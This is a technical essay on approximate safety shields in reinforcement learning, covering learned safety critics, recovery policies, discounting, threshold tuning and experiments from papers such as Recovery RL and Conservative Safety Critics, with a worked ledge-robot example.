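# Approximate shields built from learned safety critics and recovery policies

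## Learned shields and the two questions asked of them

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step *t* the agent observes the state *s* of its environment and chooses an action *a*. The environment moves to a new state, often with some randomness, and returns a number, the reward *r*. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks actions from states. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with each further step of delay shrinking a reward by a factor γ of at most 1:

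$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Nothing in that objective prevents the agent from taking dangerous actions. The agent learns what an action does by trying it, so a drone could learn about walls by hitting them. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) sorts the remedies into three families. Engineers can shape the reward to favor safe actions, constrain training with a separate cost function, or block dangerous actions before they are executed. A shield takes the third approach by checking each proposed action and replacing those it classifies as dangerous. Control engineers call it a safety filter. If its risk estimate, fallback or environment model is learned from data, it is a learned shield, and its protection is only approximate.

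The policy whose proposals the shield checks is the task policy, so named because its training aims at task reward. One replacement of a proposed action is an intervention, and a violation is entry into a state that the safety requirement forbids. The requirement can be more or less strict. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, write the strict form with a set *F* of forbidden states:

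$$\Pr[s_t \notin F \text{ for all } t] = 1$$

The chance of ever entering *F* must be zero. Much other work on safe reinforcement learning limits expected cost instead, which can allow a rare catastrophe as long as the average stays low. An intermediate requirement caps the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps.

### The classical shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the version of the shield that later work treats as classical. It needs a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events (such as "the tank never overflows"), and an abstraction, which is a coarse model of the environment with finitely many states. The abstraction must allow for everything the real environment might do.

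An algorithm uses these two inputs to build a game in which the environment plays against the agent, and solves it backwards. It first marks the forbidden states as dangerous, then repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into a dangerous one, until there are no more to add. The remaining states are safe because from each one the agent can always move to another safe state. The shield allows any action that is certain to keep the agent within these safe states.

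Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield for a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds after each switch. The shield refuses to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, since three seconds of full inflow could add six more. This limit comes from solving the game, not from the specification, and the game has 602 states even in this small example.

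The construction provably ensures that, as long as the abstraction is correct, no sequence of actions the shield allows violates the specification. The shield also provably interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could turn that action into a violation.

Planning against the worst case can be too cautious, since a drone can never rule out a strong gust of wind. Könighofer and colleagues therefore also describe probabilistic shields, which permit an action if, after it, the smallest achievable probability of a violation within *h* steps is at most ε. They tested ε values of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 on a simulated drone delivering a package between buildings, with a shield that covers the next 20 steps and wind that pushes the drone off course with a probability of 5 per cent. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations, but the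 drones allowed some risk learned faster and earned more reward than both the drone with no shield and the drone with a threshold of zero.

Könighofer and colleagues themselves point out a problem with such thresholds. The calculation assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current action. A shield can therefore approve a small risk at every step, and a policy that takes all of these risks can exceed the limit that the designers set.

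All of these guarantees hold relative to a model, which somebody has to supply. For a robot that steers by camera, the observation is a grid of pixels, and no engineer can write down how one image follows from another. He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, add that errors and human biases enter handcrafted models of complex environments. Vision adds another difficulty, because a shield can keep the agent out of every state labelled "collision" but, as Könighofer and colleagues note, cannot ensure that the vision system applies the label correctly.

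Even when the physics is known, a system can be too large to solve exactly. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a work on driver assistance in motor racing, explains that the time and memory for an exact solution grow exponentially with the number of state dimensions. Oh and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous dimensions. The simulated car in their experiments has more than 40 observation dimensions, and its equations of motion are not provided. Some filters avoid the exact solution by simulating an emergency manoeuvre forward from the current state. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) review three of them in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, and all three require known dynamics and a known manoeuvre. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) recommend learned methods for systems with many state dimensions, and reinforcement learning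 in particular for systems that engineers can access only as a black box.

### The parts of a shield, and what learning costs

A shield of any kind has three parts, which Wang and colleagues define as a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention scheme. The monitor assesses the proposed action, the fallback supplies a replacement, and the scheme determines when and how the replacement takes effect. In the commonest arrangement the scheme is a plain switch:

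$$a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) \le \varepsilon \\ \pi_{\text{rec}}(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *a* is the action the task policy proposes, $Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)$ is the monitor's estimate of its danger, and $\pi_{\text{rec}}$ is the fallback policy. The shield intervenes when $Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)$ exceeds the risk threshold ε.

The monitor and the fallback can each be learned. A learned monitor is often a safety critic, a function that scores how likely, or how close, a future violation is after a given action in a given state. Its scores come from an equation that relates the current risk to the risk one step later. The monitor can also use a world model, a learned model that predicts how the environment responds to actions. The shield simulates several futures in this model and counts those that end in a violation. A learned fallback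 is a recovery policy, which is trained with rewards for reducing risk and replaces the task policy near a hazard.

The intervention scheme is usually fixed, either as the switch above or as a search for the permitted action closest to the proposed one. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead learn part of the scheme. Their controller executes a weighted average of the proposed action and a safe one. The weight on the safe action rises with risk, and training tunes how sharply. Their safe policy, however, is a conventional controller that they design beforehand.

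For safety, the monitor matters most. A theorem in *Human-AI Safety* (2024) holds for any fallback, provided that the monitor accurately predicts whether that fallback will succeed. With an accurate monitor, a poor fallback therefore makes the shield restrictive, because the shield rejects the many actions after which the fallback could not rescue the agent. An excellent fallback with an inaccurate monitor is worse, because the monitor can approve a dangerous action without triggering the fallback.

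An experiment by Oh and colleagues comes close to isolating this effect. They trained a simulated car on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of test environments. In one, the car drives to a goal among four pillars, and in the other, it circles as fast as it can inside a square wall. They tested two shields that learned their fallbacks by the same method but used different monitors. The first monitor used a learned estimate of whether the state was safe. The second simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback, and accepted the action only if the car ended up standing still, which is known to be safe. With the simulating monitor, the car committed no violations during training on either task in any of five runs. With the learned estimate, it committed some, though fewer than under two standard training methods without a shield. Oh and colleagues attribute these violations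 to the neural network's approximation error.

A shield can keep its guarantee with a learned fallback, but not with a learned monitor. The remedy in this experiment requires a faithful simulator at every step, so most users of learned shields cannot copy it.

*State-action control barrier functions* (2023) shows that a filter with a learned safety function can still ensure safety if the function's error is bounded and sufficiently small. The error is bounded on any closed and bounded region if both the true function and its approximation are continuous. It is harder to show that the error is small enough everywhere the agent might go, and without that the theorem does not guarantee safety.

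He et al., whose shield uses a learned world model, acknowledge that they give up the formal guarantee. They also note that, unless some form of pre-training is possible, the agent has to visit unsafe states during training, because the shield has no other way to learn to recognize them. A classical shield, by contrast, protects the agent from the first step.

### Safe with the shield, safe without it

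"The agent is safe" can refer to the shielded policy, which is the task policy and its shield acting together, or to the bare task policy, which acts without the shield. Evidence that one is safe is not evidence that the other is. For example, if a task policy steers at a wall a hundred times a day and its shield corrects it every time, the shielded policy never crashes, but the task policy would soon crash without the shield.

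The theory of shielding is mostly about the task policy and the shield together. Oh and colleagues prove that an agent trained and deployed behind the same perfect shield can do as well in the long run as the best policy that never violates the constraint. The task policy need not be aware of the shield. Their theorem does not cover that policy on its own, and they advise keeping the shield on. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that if the shield replaces an unsafe action and the learner credits the resulting reward to the action it
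 proposed, then "the agent never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions", and the shield has to stay. They keep it on even when the learner is punished for each unsafe proposal, since the punishment does not guarantee that such proposals disappear from the final policy.

The bare task policy matters even if nobody switches the shield off, unless the shield is perfect. A learned shield sometimes misses a danger, and the robot then executes whatever the task policy proposed. Such a miss does less harm if the task policy is cautious than if it has come to rely on the shield.

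A learned shield therefore raises two questions. The first is whether it still protects in states that its training data did not cover. The second is how well the task policy avoids hazards after the shield is removed, which is called persistence. Violation counts from shielded training answer neither question, and each needs a different experiment. One can test protection by changing the environment with the shield still on, and persistence by removing the shield without changing the environment.

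### The ledge

A small numerical example illustrates these questions. A robot at a ledge can take two routes to its goal. On the shortcut, which runs along the edge, it reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and receives a reward of 10. With probability 0.2 it falls, which ends the episode with no reward. The robot always reaches the goal on the detour, but this route is slower and the reward is only 7.

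The expected reward is 0.8 × 10 = 8 for the shortcut and 7 for the detour. A task policy trained on reward alone will therefore choose the shortcut. That choice is correct under this reward, which penalizes a fall only by the loss of the 10.

The robot now gets a shield with a risk threshold of 0.1 and a recovery policy that takes the detour. If the safety critic is accurate, it scores the shortcut at 0.2, so the shield intervenes and the robot takes the detour and never falls. Without the shield, the task policy may well still prefer the shortcut, depending on what it learned while the shield was correcting it.

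One step earlier, the robot chooses whether to approach the ledge. It does not fall during that step, so any risk in approaching comes from what happens next. The critic's score for approaching therefore depends on which policy it assumes will control the robot at the ledge: the task policy, which favors the shortcut, or the recovery policy, which does not.

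## How a safety critic estimates the risk of an action

An action can lead to a violation many steps later, after the agent has taken many others. A safety critic has to score the action at the start, before anyone knows how things will turn out. It has little to learn from. In most designs the environment returns only a signal *c*, which is 1 if the current state is a violation and 0 if it is not. The commonest kind of critic uses this signal to estimate the discounted probability of a future violation:

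$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{k}\, c_{t+k} \;\middle|\; s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

Here 𝔼 is the expected value and $c_{t+k}$ is the signal *k* steps from now. The discount factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ lies between 0 and 1, and designers choose it separately from the γ that discounts rewards. An episode ends at its first violation, so *c* equals 1 at most once, and with $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$ the expected sum is the probability that a violation ever happens. With a smaller $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$, later violations count for less.

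Computing this sum directly would mean following every possible future to its end. The same quantity also satisfies a recursive equation that needs only one step:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\right]$$

The next state is *s'* and the action taken there is *a'*. If *s* is a violation, then *c* = 1, the second term disappears and the score is 1. Otherwise *c* = 0, and the score is $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ times the average score one step later. The average is taken over both the environment's randomness and the policy's choice of *a'*. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trained a critic with this equation. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) combined such a critic with a separate recovery policy.

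### One training update

A neural network computes the scores and learns from stored transitions, each of which records *s*, *a*, *s'* and *c*. Suppose the robot at the ledge takes the shortcut and falls. The stored transition then contains the ledge, the shortcut, the bottom of the drop and *c* = 0, because standing at the ledge is not a violation. Suppose the network currently scores the shortcut at 0.05 and the fallen state at 0.9. It learned the 0.9 from records of the fallen state, where *c* = 1 sets the correct score to 1.

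With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$, the right-hand side of the equation is 0 + 1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, which is the target for the shortcut. The loss is the squared difference between score and target, (0.05 − 0.9)² ≈ 0.72, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. If the adjustment closes a tenth of the gap, the shortcut's new score is 0.135.

When the robot crosses safely, the target is 0 and the update lowers the score. A squared loss is smallest when the score equals the average of its targets. One crossing in five ends in a fall, so with enough data the shortcut's score settles near 0.2.

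The 0.9 in this update is itself an estimate, so the network learns partly from its own output. Researchers call this bootstrapping. Each update to the network would also shift the target that its score is supposed to approach, so Srinivasan and colleagues compute targets with a delayed copy of the critic, called a target network.

### What discounting does to the score

If $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 0.5 instead of 1, the shortcut scores 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The shield intervenes only above its risk threshold of 0.1, so it now allows the shortcut, even though the robot is as likely to fall as before. A discounted score is not a probability, so a threshold of 0.1 does not limit the chance of a violation to 10 per cent.

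Discounting also limits how far ahead the shield can react. A violation that is certain to happen in *k* steps scores $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^k$, which drops to the threshold ε or below once *k* reaches

$$k = \frac{\ln \varepsilon}{\ln \gamma_{\text{risk}}}$$

Srinivasan and colleagues use $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.7$ and ε = 0.1 by default, which puts the cutoff at about 6.5 steps. An action that makes a fall certain six steps later scores 0.118 and triggers the shield, but if the fall is seven steps away, the action scores 0.082 and is allowed. Whether six steps of warning are enough depends on how fast the agent can stop or turn.

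Designers accept this because an undiscounted equation can have many solutions. Take a robot that stays parked in a safe place. Its next state is the same as its current one and *c* is 0, so with $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$ the equation becomes *Q* = *Q*, which any value satisfies, even though the correct value is 0. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.9$ it becomes *Q* = 0.9*Q*, and 0 is the only solution. In general, a discount makes the update a contraction: each round of updates shrinks the difference between any two candidate solutions, so there can be only one.

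Castellano and Min (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, try to remove the discount. Their critic outputs either safe or unsafe and applies to deterministic environments. Its equation still has several solutions, but they show that each one, except for a single spurious solution, describes a region in which the agent can avoid failure forever. Another option is to count only the next *H* steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains a critic to predict the probability of staying safe over that horizon. This is a real probability, but it excludes any violation after step *H*.

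### The policy that acts next

In the recursive equation, the policy that acts next chooses *a'*. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$, approaching the ledge therefore has a risk value of 0.2 if the task policy, acting without the shield, will take the shortcut next, and 0 if the shield will send the robot on the detour.

Srinivasan and colleagues define their critic to estimate the risk of an action assuming that the policy it filters chooses the later actions. They do this because the stored data include the behaviour of early, nearly random policies. A critic that learned from all of the data would score even a cautious action as dangerous, because reckless actions often followed it. If the filtered policy acts next, a safe action correctly gets a low score.

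However, this definition is circular, because the critic's scores determine which actions the shield allows, and those actions determine what the scores should be. If the designers of the ledge robot raise the threshold from 0.1 to 0.3, the shield now allows the shortcut, and the correct score for approaching the ledge rises from 0 to 0.2, although the ledge is the same. A critic trained under one threshold may therefore be wrong under another.

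In practice, Srinivasan and colleagues depart from their own definition by drawing the *a'* in the target from the unfiltered policy, although they collect the data with the filtered one. Early in training, the critic overestimated risk so much that it rejected most safe actions, and this change kept the agent learning. According to the equation, the change also pulls the scores toward the risk of the bare task policy, so approaching the ledge would score closer to 0.2 than to 0. Thananjeyan and colleagues use the same equation but take *a'* from the combination of task policy and recovery policy that acts in the environment, so their critic measures a different risk.

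A critic trained on shielded behaviour estimates the risk of the task policy with the shield in place, not the risk of the task policy alone. For example, it assigns a risk of 0 to approaching a ledge because the shield prevents falls, although one approach in five ends in a fall without the shield.

### The probability critic in use

Srinivasan and colleagues train in two phases. First the agent practices an easier version of its task in a setting that tolerates failures, and the critic learns from those failures. Then the agent learns the real task while the critic filters its actions. The filter draws several candidate actions from the task policy, discards those the critic scores above a risk threshold and picks among the rest, favoring those the task policy prefers. The method has no recovery policy, so if every candidate exceeds the threshold, the filter takes the one with the lowest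 score. In the first phase, the filter picks actions just below the threshold because these are the most informative about where the boundary between safe and unsafe actions lies.

They prove that the discounted probability of failure stays below the threshold throughout the second phase, on four assumptions:

- The critic is exact for every state and action the agent has experienced.
- The data from the first phase cover everything the agent meets in the second.
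- Every safe state offers an action that can lead to another safe state.
- An action that can cause a violation does so with a probability greater than the threshold.

They make these assumptions for the proof but not for their experiments. The ledge robot meets the last assumption because its 0.2 chance of falling exceeds the threshold of 0.1. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.5$, the shield still allows the shortcut. This does not contradict the theorem, which limits only the discounted probability, not the actual one.

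The experiments ran in simulation. In one task, which resembles the ledge, an agent can cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take the long way round. It fell 1 per cent of the time while learning the target task. A four-legged robot that practised at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to run at 0.4 fell about 5 per cent of the time. Without the critic, it fell roughly three times as often. A robot hand that had to rotate a cube dropped it less often with the critic than with any other method, though the agent without a critic did the task better. The training objective also discouraged the task policy from choosing actions with high risk scores, so these results are not due to the filter alone.

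### The conservative critic

A critic that errs should preferably err on the side of caution. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, build this preference into training by adding a term to the loss:

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[(Q(s,a) - \text{target})^2\right]$$

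Here *D* is the stored data and π is the current task policy. The second part is the ordinary squared loss. Since training minimizes the whole expression, the first part lowers the scores of actions in the data and raises the scores of actions the current policy would choose. These effects cancel if the policy behaves as it did in the data, but if it has started to prefer new actions, their scores rise and the critic overestimates the risk of actions it has not yet seen. The weight α sets the strength of the effect.

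The threshold in this design adjusts itself. Designers choose χ, the probability of failure they will accept in an episode, and the program computes

$$\varepsilon = (1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat{V})$$

where $\hat{V}$ is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and one failure in a hundred episodes, the threshold is 0.0002. If failures exceed χ, the threshold turns negative and no action can pass. The program tries up to 100 candidates from the task policy and, if all of them fail the test, executes the one with the lowest score.

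Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the chance of failure after each policy update is at most

$$\chi + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\, m}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The sampling error ζ shrinks as the agent gathers more data. Δ is the critic's average overestimate of risk, and it is subtracted, so a more pessimistic critic gives a tighter bound. The last term accounts for the change in the policy. Its δ limits how far one update can move the policy, and its *m* is the largest average change in risk that the new policy's actions cause in any state.

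This bound is weak for the settings Bharadhwaj and colleagues used, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. The last term is then about 1,400 times *m*, so even an *m* of 0.001 adds 1.4 to a limit on a probability. Only the overestimate, Δ, can offset this. They can guarantee only that *m* is at most 2, and when *m* is 2 their condition requires Δ to exceed about 28. Δ cannot come close to 28 because they cap the critic's scores at 1. Unless *m* is tiny, the theorem does not limit failures in their experiments, and only the measured results support the method.

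They tested the conservative critic on five simulated tasks, with four runs each. In two tasks, a point-shaped agent or a car had to avoid traps. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it or keep a block inside a boundary. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. They report up to 50 per cent fewer catastrophic failures than earlier methods for safe exploration, with similar or better task reward. Two of the earlier methods also got close to zero failures eventually, but the conservative critic got there much sooner.

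Even with χ = 0 there were quite a few failures, mostly early in training, when the critic was still inaccurate. Average failures fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. It is unclear how much the overestimation contributed. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found nearly the same performance, which is surprising if overestimation accounts for most of the method's effect.

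### The reachability critic

Both designs so far learn from a signal that says only whether a violation has occurred. A reachability critic learns from a safety margin *h*(*s*), such as the distance to the nearest wall, which is negative in forbidden states. *CrossSafe* (2026) defines the value of a state as the smallest margin on the path ahead, if the agent acts as well as possible from now on:

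$$V(s) = \sup_{\pi}\, \inf_{t \ge 0}\, h(s_t), \qquad V(s) = \min\{h(s),\ \max_{a} V(f(s,a))\}$$

The function *f* gives the next state, which is deterministic here. In the recursive form on the right, the value is the smaller of the current margin and the best value the agent can reach in one step.

A car ten metres from a wall has a margin of 10 at any speed. If it can stop in six metres, its value is 4. If it needs twelve, it ends up two metres past the wall's surface even under the best control, so its value is −2. Higher values are safer in this design, so the shield intervenes when a proposed action would bring the value below zero.

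The score is now calculated as if the safest possible policy, rather than the task policy or the shielded policy, acts next, as in the probabilistic shields of Könighofer and colleagues. This can make the score too optimistic for a real shield, whose fallback may brake later than the best controller would. Someone also has to supply the margin. Bharadhwaj and colleagues object to that requirement, and their critic needs only the signal *c*. But the margin provides information at every step, even when nothing goes wrong.

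The version in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles randomness by adding disturbances and assuming the worst of them. At the ledge, such a critic would reject the shortcut whether the chance of falling were 20 per cent or 0.2 per cent. Approaching the ledge would still count as safe, because the detour remains available. *EigenSafe* (2025) points out that reachability values do not correspond to the probability of staying safe, and argues for critics calibrated to that probability. For example, a designer cannot tell from a value of 4 metres how often the car will crash.

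The undiscounted reachability equation has the same trouble as the parked robot, and the usual remedy is again a discount. *$\lambda$-Reachability* (2026) credits it to Fisac and colleagues. In the notation above, it reads

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma\,\min\{h(s),\ \max_{a} V(f(s,a))\}$$

As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the undiscounted value. When γ is below 1, the present margin can outweigh a future collision. For example, if a car is 10 metres from a wall, its best next state has a value of −1, and γ is 0.9, the formula gives 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1. The undiscounted value is −1, so discounting makes an unsafe state count as safe. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticizes earlier discounted versions for changing what the value means. It proposes a version that preserves the zero boundary between safe and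 unsafe states, and reports close agreement with exact solutions in numerical tests.

### Missed hazards and needless interventions

The shield misses a hazard when the critic scores a dangerous action as safe, and it intervenes unnecessarily and hurts task performance when the critic scores a safe action as dangerous.

When the training data contains few violations, the critic mostly errs by missing hazards. In one of the training sets that Thananjeyan and colleagues used, 363 of 20,000 transitions contained a violation, so a network that always predicted "safe" would rarely be wrong about the current state. A good shield makes the shortage worse because it prevents the violations that the critic needs to learn from. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* warns that the training data can then drift toward safe examples until the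 critic forgets failures it once recognized. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, lists such forgetting and the need for many samples among the obstacles for learned reachability critics.

The remedy in the receding-horizon work is to keep safe and unsafe transitions in separate stores and draw from both throughout training. This can make the critic overestimate risk instead. If half the shortcut transitions in each batch are falls, the average target is 0.5, although the robot falls only one time in five. Unless the designers correct for the changed proportions, the shield will block actions whose true risk is well within its limit.

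Bootstrapping can make the critic underestimate or overestimate risk, because a wrong score for one state becomes part of the target for the state before it. If the critic scores the bottom of the drop at 0.3 instead of 1, its risk estimate for the shortcut converges to 0.06, and a shield with a threshold of 0.1 allows the shortcut. If it scores the safe far side at 0.3 instead of 0, the estimate converges to 0.44 and the shield blocks the shortcut. If it also scores the detour's end point at 0.3, the shield blocks the detour too.

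When a filter picks the lowest of 100 noisy risk scores, it tends to pick an action whose risk the critic has underestimated, which makes missed hazards more likely. Thananjeyan and colleagues counter this by training two critics and using the higher score. Adding a constant to the estimate is less reliable. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026), which deals with agents trained under a cost limit, tested adding 3, 5 and 15 to the estimated cost. The agents violated the limit more often with 5 than with 3.

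Overestimates of risk can be harder to correct than underestimates. If the critic underestimates an action's risk, the agent sooner or later takes the action and suffers a violation, and the new data raise the score. But the shield blocks actions that score too high, so the agent may never collect the data that would lower their scores. A very pessimistic critic can stop the agent from acting at all. Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that without their cap of 100 candidates, the program could search forever for an action that passes.

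Even a perfect critic needs a risk threshold above which it blocks an action. If the threshold is too high, hazards get through, and if it is too low, useful actions are blocked. Srinivasan and colleagues found that, in the task with a bridge between lava pits, the agent took the long way round with a threshold of 0.05 and went straight across with 0.2. They recommend tuning the threshold in the first phase because testing values on the real task would be unsafe.

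The threshold cannot be tuned separately from the discount factor. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned both for each task and chose discount factors between 0.5 and 0.85 and thresholds between 0.05 and 0.35. For a maze, they used a discount factor of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15. With these settings, a collision that is certain to happen in three steps scores 0.125, which is too low to trigger the shield. A higher discount factor gives earlier warning, but they found that if it is too high, the estimated risk spreads over so much of the map that the critic's scores barely separate safe places from dangerous ones.

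## How a recovery policy takes over near a hazard

A shield that rejects an action has to execute another one. The filter of Srinivasan and colleagues samples further candidates from the task policy, which fails when all of them are dangerous. Recovery RL, the method of Thananjeyan and colleagues, handles such cases with a separate recovery policy trained only to lower the safety critic's score.

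Most earlier methods trained a single policy for both reward and safety. The two aims often conflict, and someone has to choose a weight to balance them. Training two policies gives each a single aim, and the risk threshold determines which one acts.

### Recovery RL step by step

The designers start by collecting violations. For navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent at random spots and drove it into the nearest obstacle. For tasks with blocks, a simple controller moved a gripper toward the target block and added random noise once it was close, so that it often knocked something over. These offline data need not include any successes at the task. The violations are real (the data for a physical robot had 649 in 6,000 transitions), but people decide when and how they happen.

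The critic and the recovery policy train on these data before the task policy takes its first step. After that, every time step runs as follows:

1. The task policy proposes an action and the critic scores it.
2. If the score is above the risk threshold, the recovery policy's action replaces the proposed one.
3. The program stores the outcome twice. The task policy's record pairs it with the proposed action, a device called action relabelling. The record for the critic and the recovery policy contains the executed action and the violation signal.
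4. The task policy, the recovery policy and the critic all train on their records.

To the task policy, the shield is part of the environment. If the policy proposes the shortcut at the ledge, the agent ends up on the detour, as if the environment's dynamics led there. This environment keeps changing because the critic and the recovery policy keep learning. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that learning in a changing environment is hard to analyse, and they leave formal guarantees to future work. The shield protects the agent if the critic is correct and the recovery policy reduces the risk, but training doesn't ensure either.

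### Two ways to find a recovery action

Thananjeyan and colleagues built two versions of the recovery policy. The model-free version is a neural network that outputs an action directly. Training uses the critic's gradient, which shows how a small change in the action would change the risk score, to adjust the network so that its actions score lower. The network does not predict where an action leads and relies on the critic for that.

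The model-based version learns to predict the next state and uses the predictions to plan. At each step it simulates many sequences of actions and looks for the one with the lowest total

$$\sum_{i=0}^{H} Q_{\text{risk}}(\hat{s}_{t+i},\, a_{t+i})$$

where $\hat{s}_{t+i}$ is the predicted state *i* steps ahead and $\hat{s}_t$ is the current state. The robot executes only the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. The horizon *H* was between 5 and 15 steps, depending on the task. For tasks with camera images, the planner predicted compressed descriptions of the images instead of positions.

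Planning can make up for some of the critic's mistakes. Suppose that near a wall the critic scores the risk of a left turn at 0.05 and of braking at 0.10, but the left turn is actually more dangerous. The model-free policy learns to turn left. The planner also scores the states that follow and adds those scores to the first. If the later scores are 0.6 and 0.8 after the left turn but 0.10 and 0.05 after braking, the totals are 1.45 and 0.25, and the robot brakes. This works only if the critic is right about the later states and the model predicts them correctly.

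### The experiments

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each. In three tasks, a point-shaped agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The fourth was a maze with camera images as the only input. In the other two, a gripper had to lift a red block from among its neighbours without tipping any block by 15 degrees, and one of these added an arm that swept back and forth through the workspace. They also ran a physical test, with three seeds, on a surgical robot called the da Vinci Research Kit. The robot used an overhead camera and had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching the obstacles in between.

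The Recovery RL paper compares its method with five earlier methods for safe reinforcement learning. One subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward at each violation. The other four use a safety critic to penalize the task policy for risky actions, and the method of Srinivasan and colleagues also uses the critic to filter actions. All methods trained the task policy with the same algorithm, and the four critic-based methods had the same offline data and critic design as Recovery RL. Differences in results between these four and Recovery RL should therefore come mostly from how each method uses its critic.

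The measure of success was a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{task successes} + 1}{\text{violations} + 1}$$

In simulation, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method, and on the surgical robot it was 3 times as high. Very different results can produce similar ratios. An agent with 19 successes and no violations scores 20, about the same as one with 100 successes and 4 violations. The separate counts are reassuring because Recovery RL usually succeeded about as often as its competitors and committed fewer violations. On the task with the moving arm, however, it succeeded less often than the best competitor.

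Other details of the comparison favour Recovery RL. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the critic's discount factor and the risk threshold for their own method first, then used the same values for the others. For most of those, they tuned only the penalty weight. On the surgical robot they ran one of the five earlier methods and an agent with no safety measures, so the factor of 3 comes from a comparison with a single competing method over three seeds. The ratio also leaves out the violations in the offline data. This is fair when comparing methods that share those data, but a user who cannot tolerate any violations would have to count them.

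The ablations, which removed parts of the method to see what each contributes, also used the block-lifting task without the moving arm. Performance collapsed without pretraining, but fell much less when the critic and the recovery policy were pretrained and then not updated during the task, so most of the protection came from the examples collected beforehand. The method still worked well with 1,000 offline transitions instead of 20,000, and got markedly worse only with fewer than 1,000. A sample of 1,000 with the same mix as the full set would contain only about 18 violations.

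These violations were of the same kind, and in the same place, as the ones the agent later had to avoid. The result gives little indication of how many examples a shield needs if the hazards vary.

### Late detection or weak recovery

When Recovery RL did fail, which part of the shield was at fault? Thananjeyan and colleagues counted how many of the violations happened while the recovery policy was already in control:

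| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Block lifting | 95% | 98% |
| Block lifting with moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Maze from camera images | 72% | 58% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | not run |

On the surgical robot, every collision happened while the task policy was in control, so the critic had failed to detect the danger. In the mazes and in plain block lifting, most violations happened even though the critic had triggered the recovery policy.

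Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging. They suggest that the shield could call a human supervisor if a recovery policy is hard to learn. But that only works if the warning leaves the supervisor enough time to act. These percentages don't show whether it does, because they include late warnings among the recovery policy's failures.

The settings suggest that the recovery policy had little time to act. With the low discount factor used in the maze, even an accurate critic could trigger recovery at most two steps before a collision that was certain to happen. No human supervisor could react within two steps of a control loop, and even the best possible recovery policy might not avoid the collision in that time.

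In block lifting, the strength of the recovery policy does seem to matter, because the model-based version did far better than the model-free one. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates for errors in the critic. However, the model-based version's settings also let it trigger up to six steps before a violation that was certain to happen, compared with four for the model-free version. Better recovery and earlier detection may both have contributed.

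To separate the two explanations, one would check whether any sequence of actions could still have avoided the violation when the recovery policy took over. If so, recovery was too weak; otherwise, detection was too late. The closest thing to such a test comes from agents built on language models.

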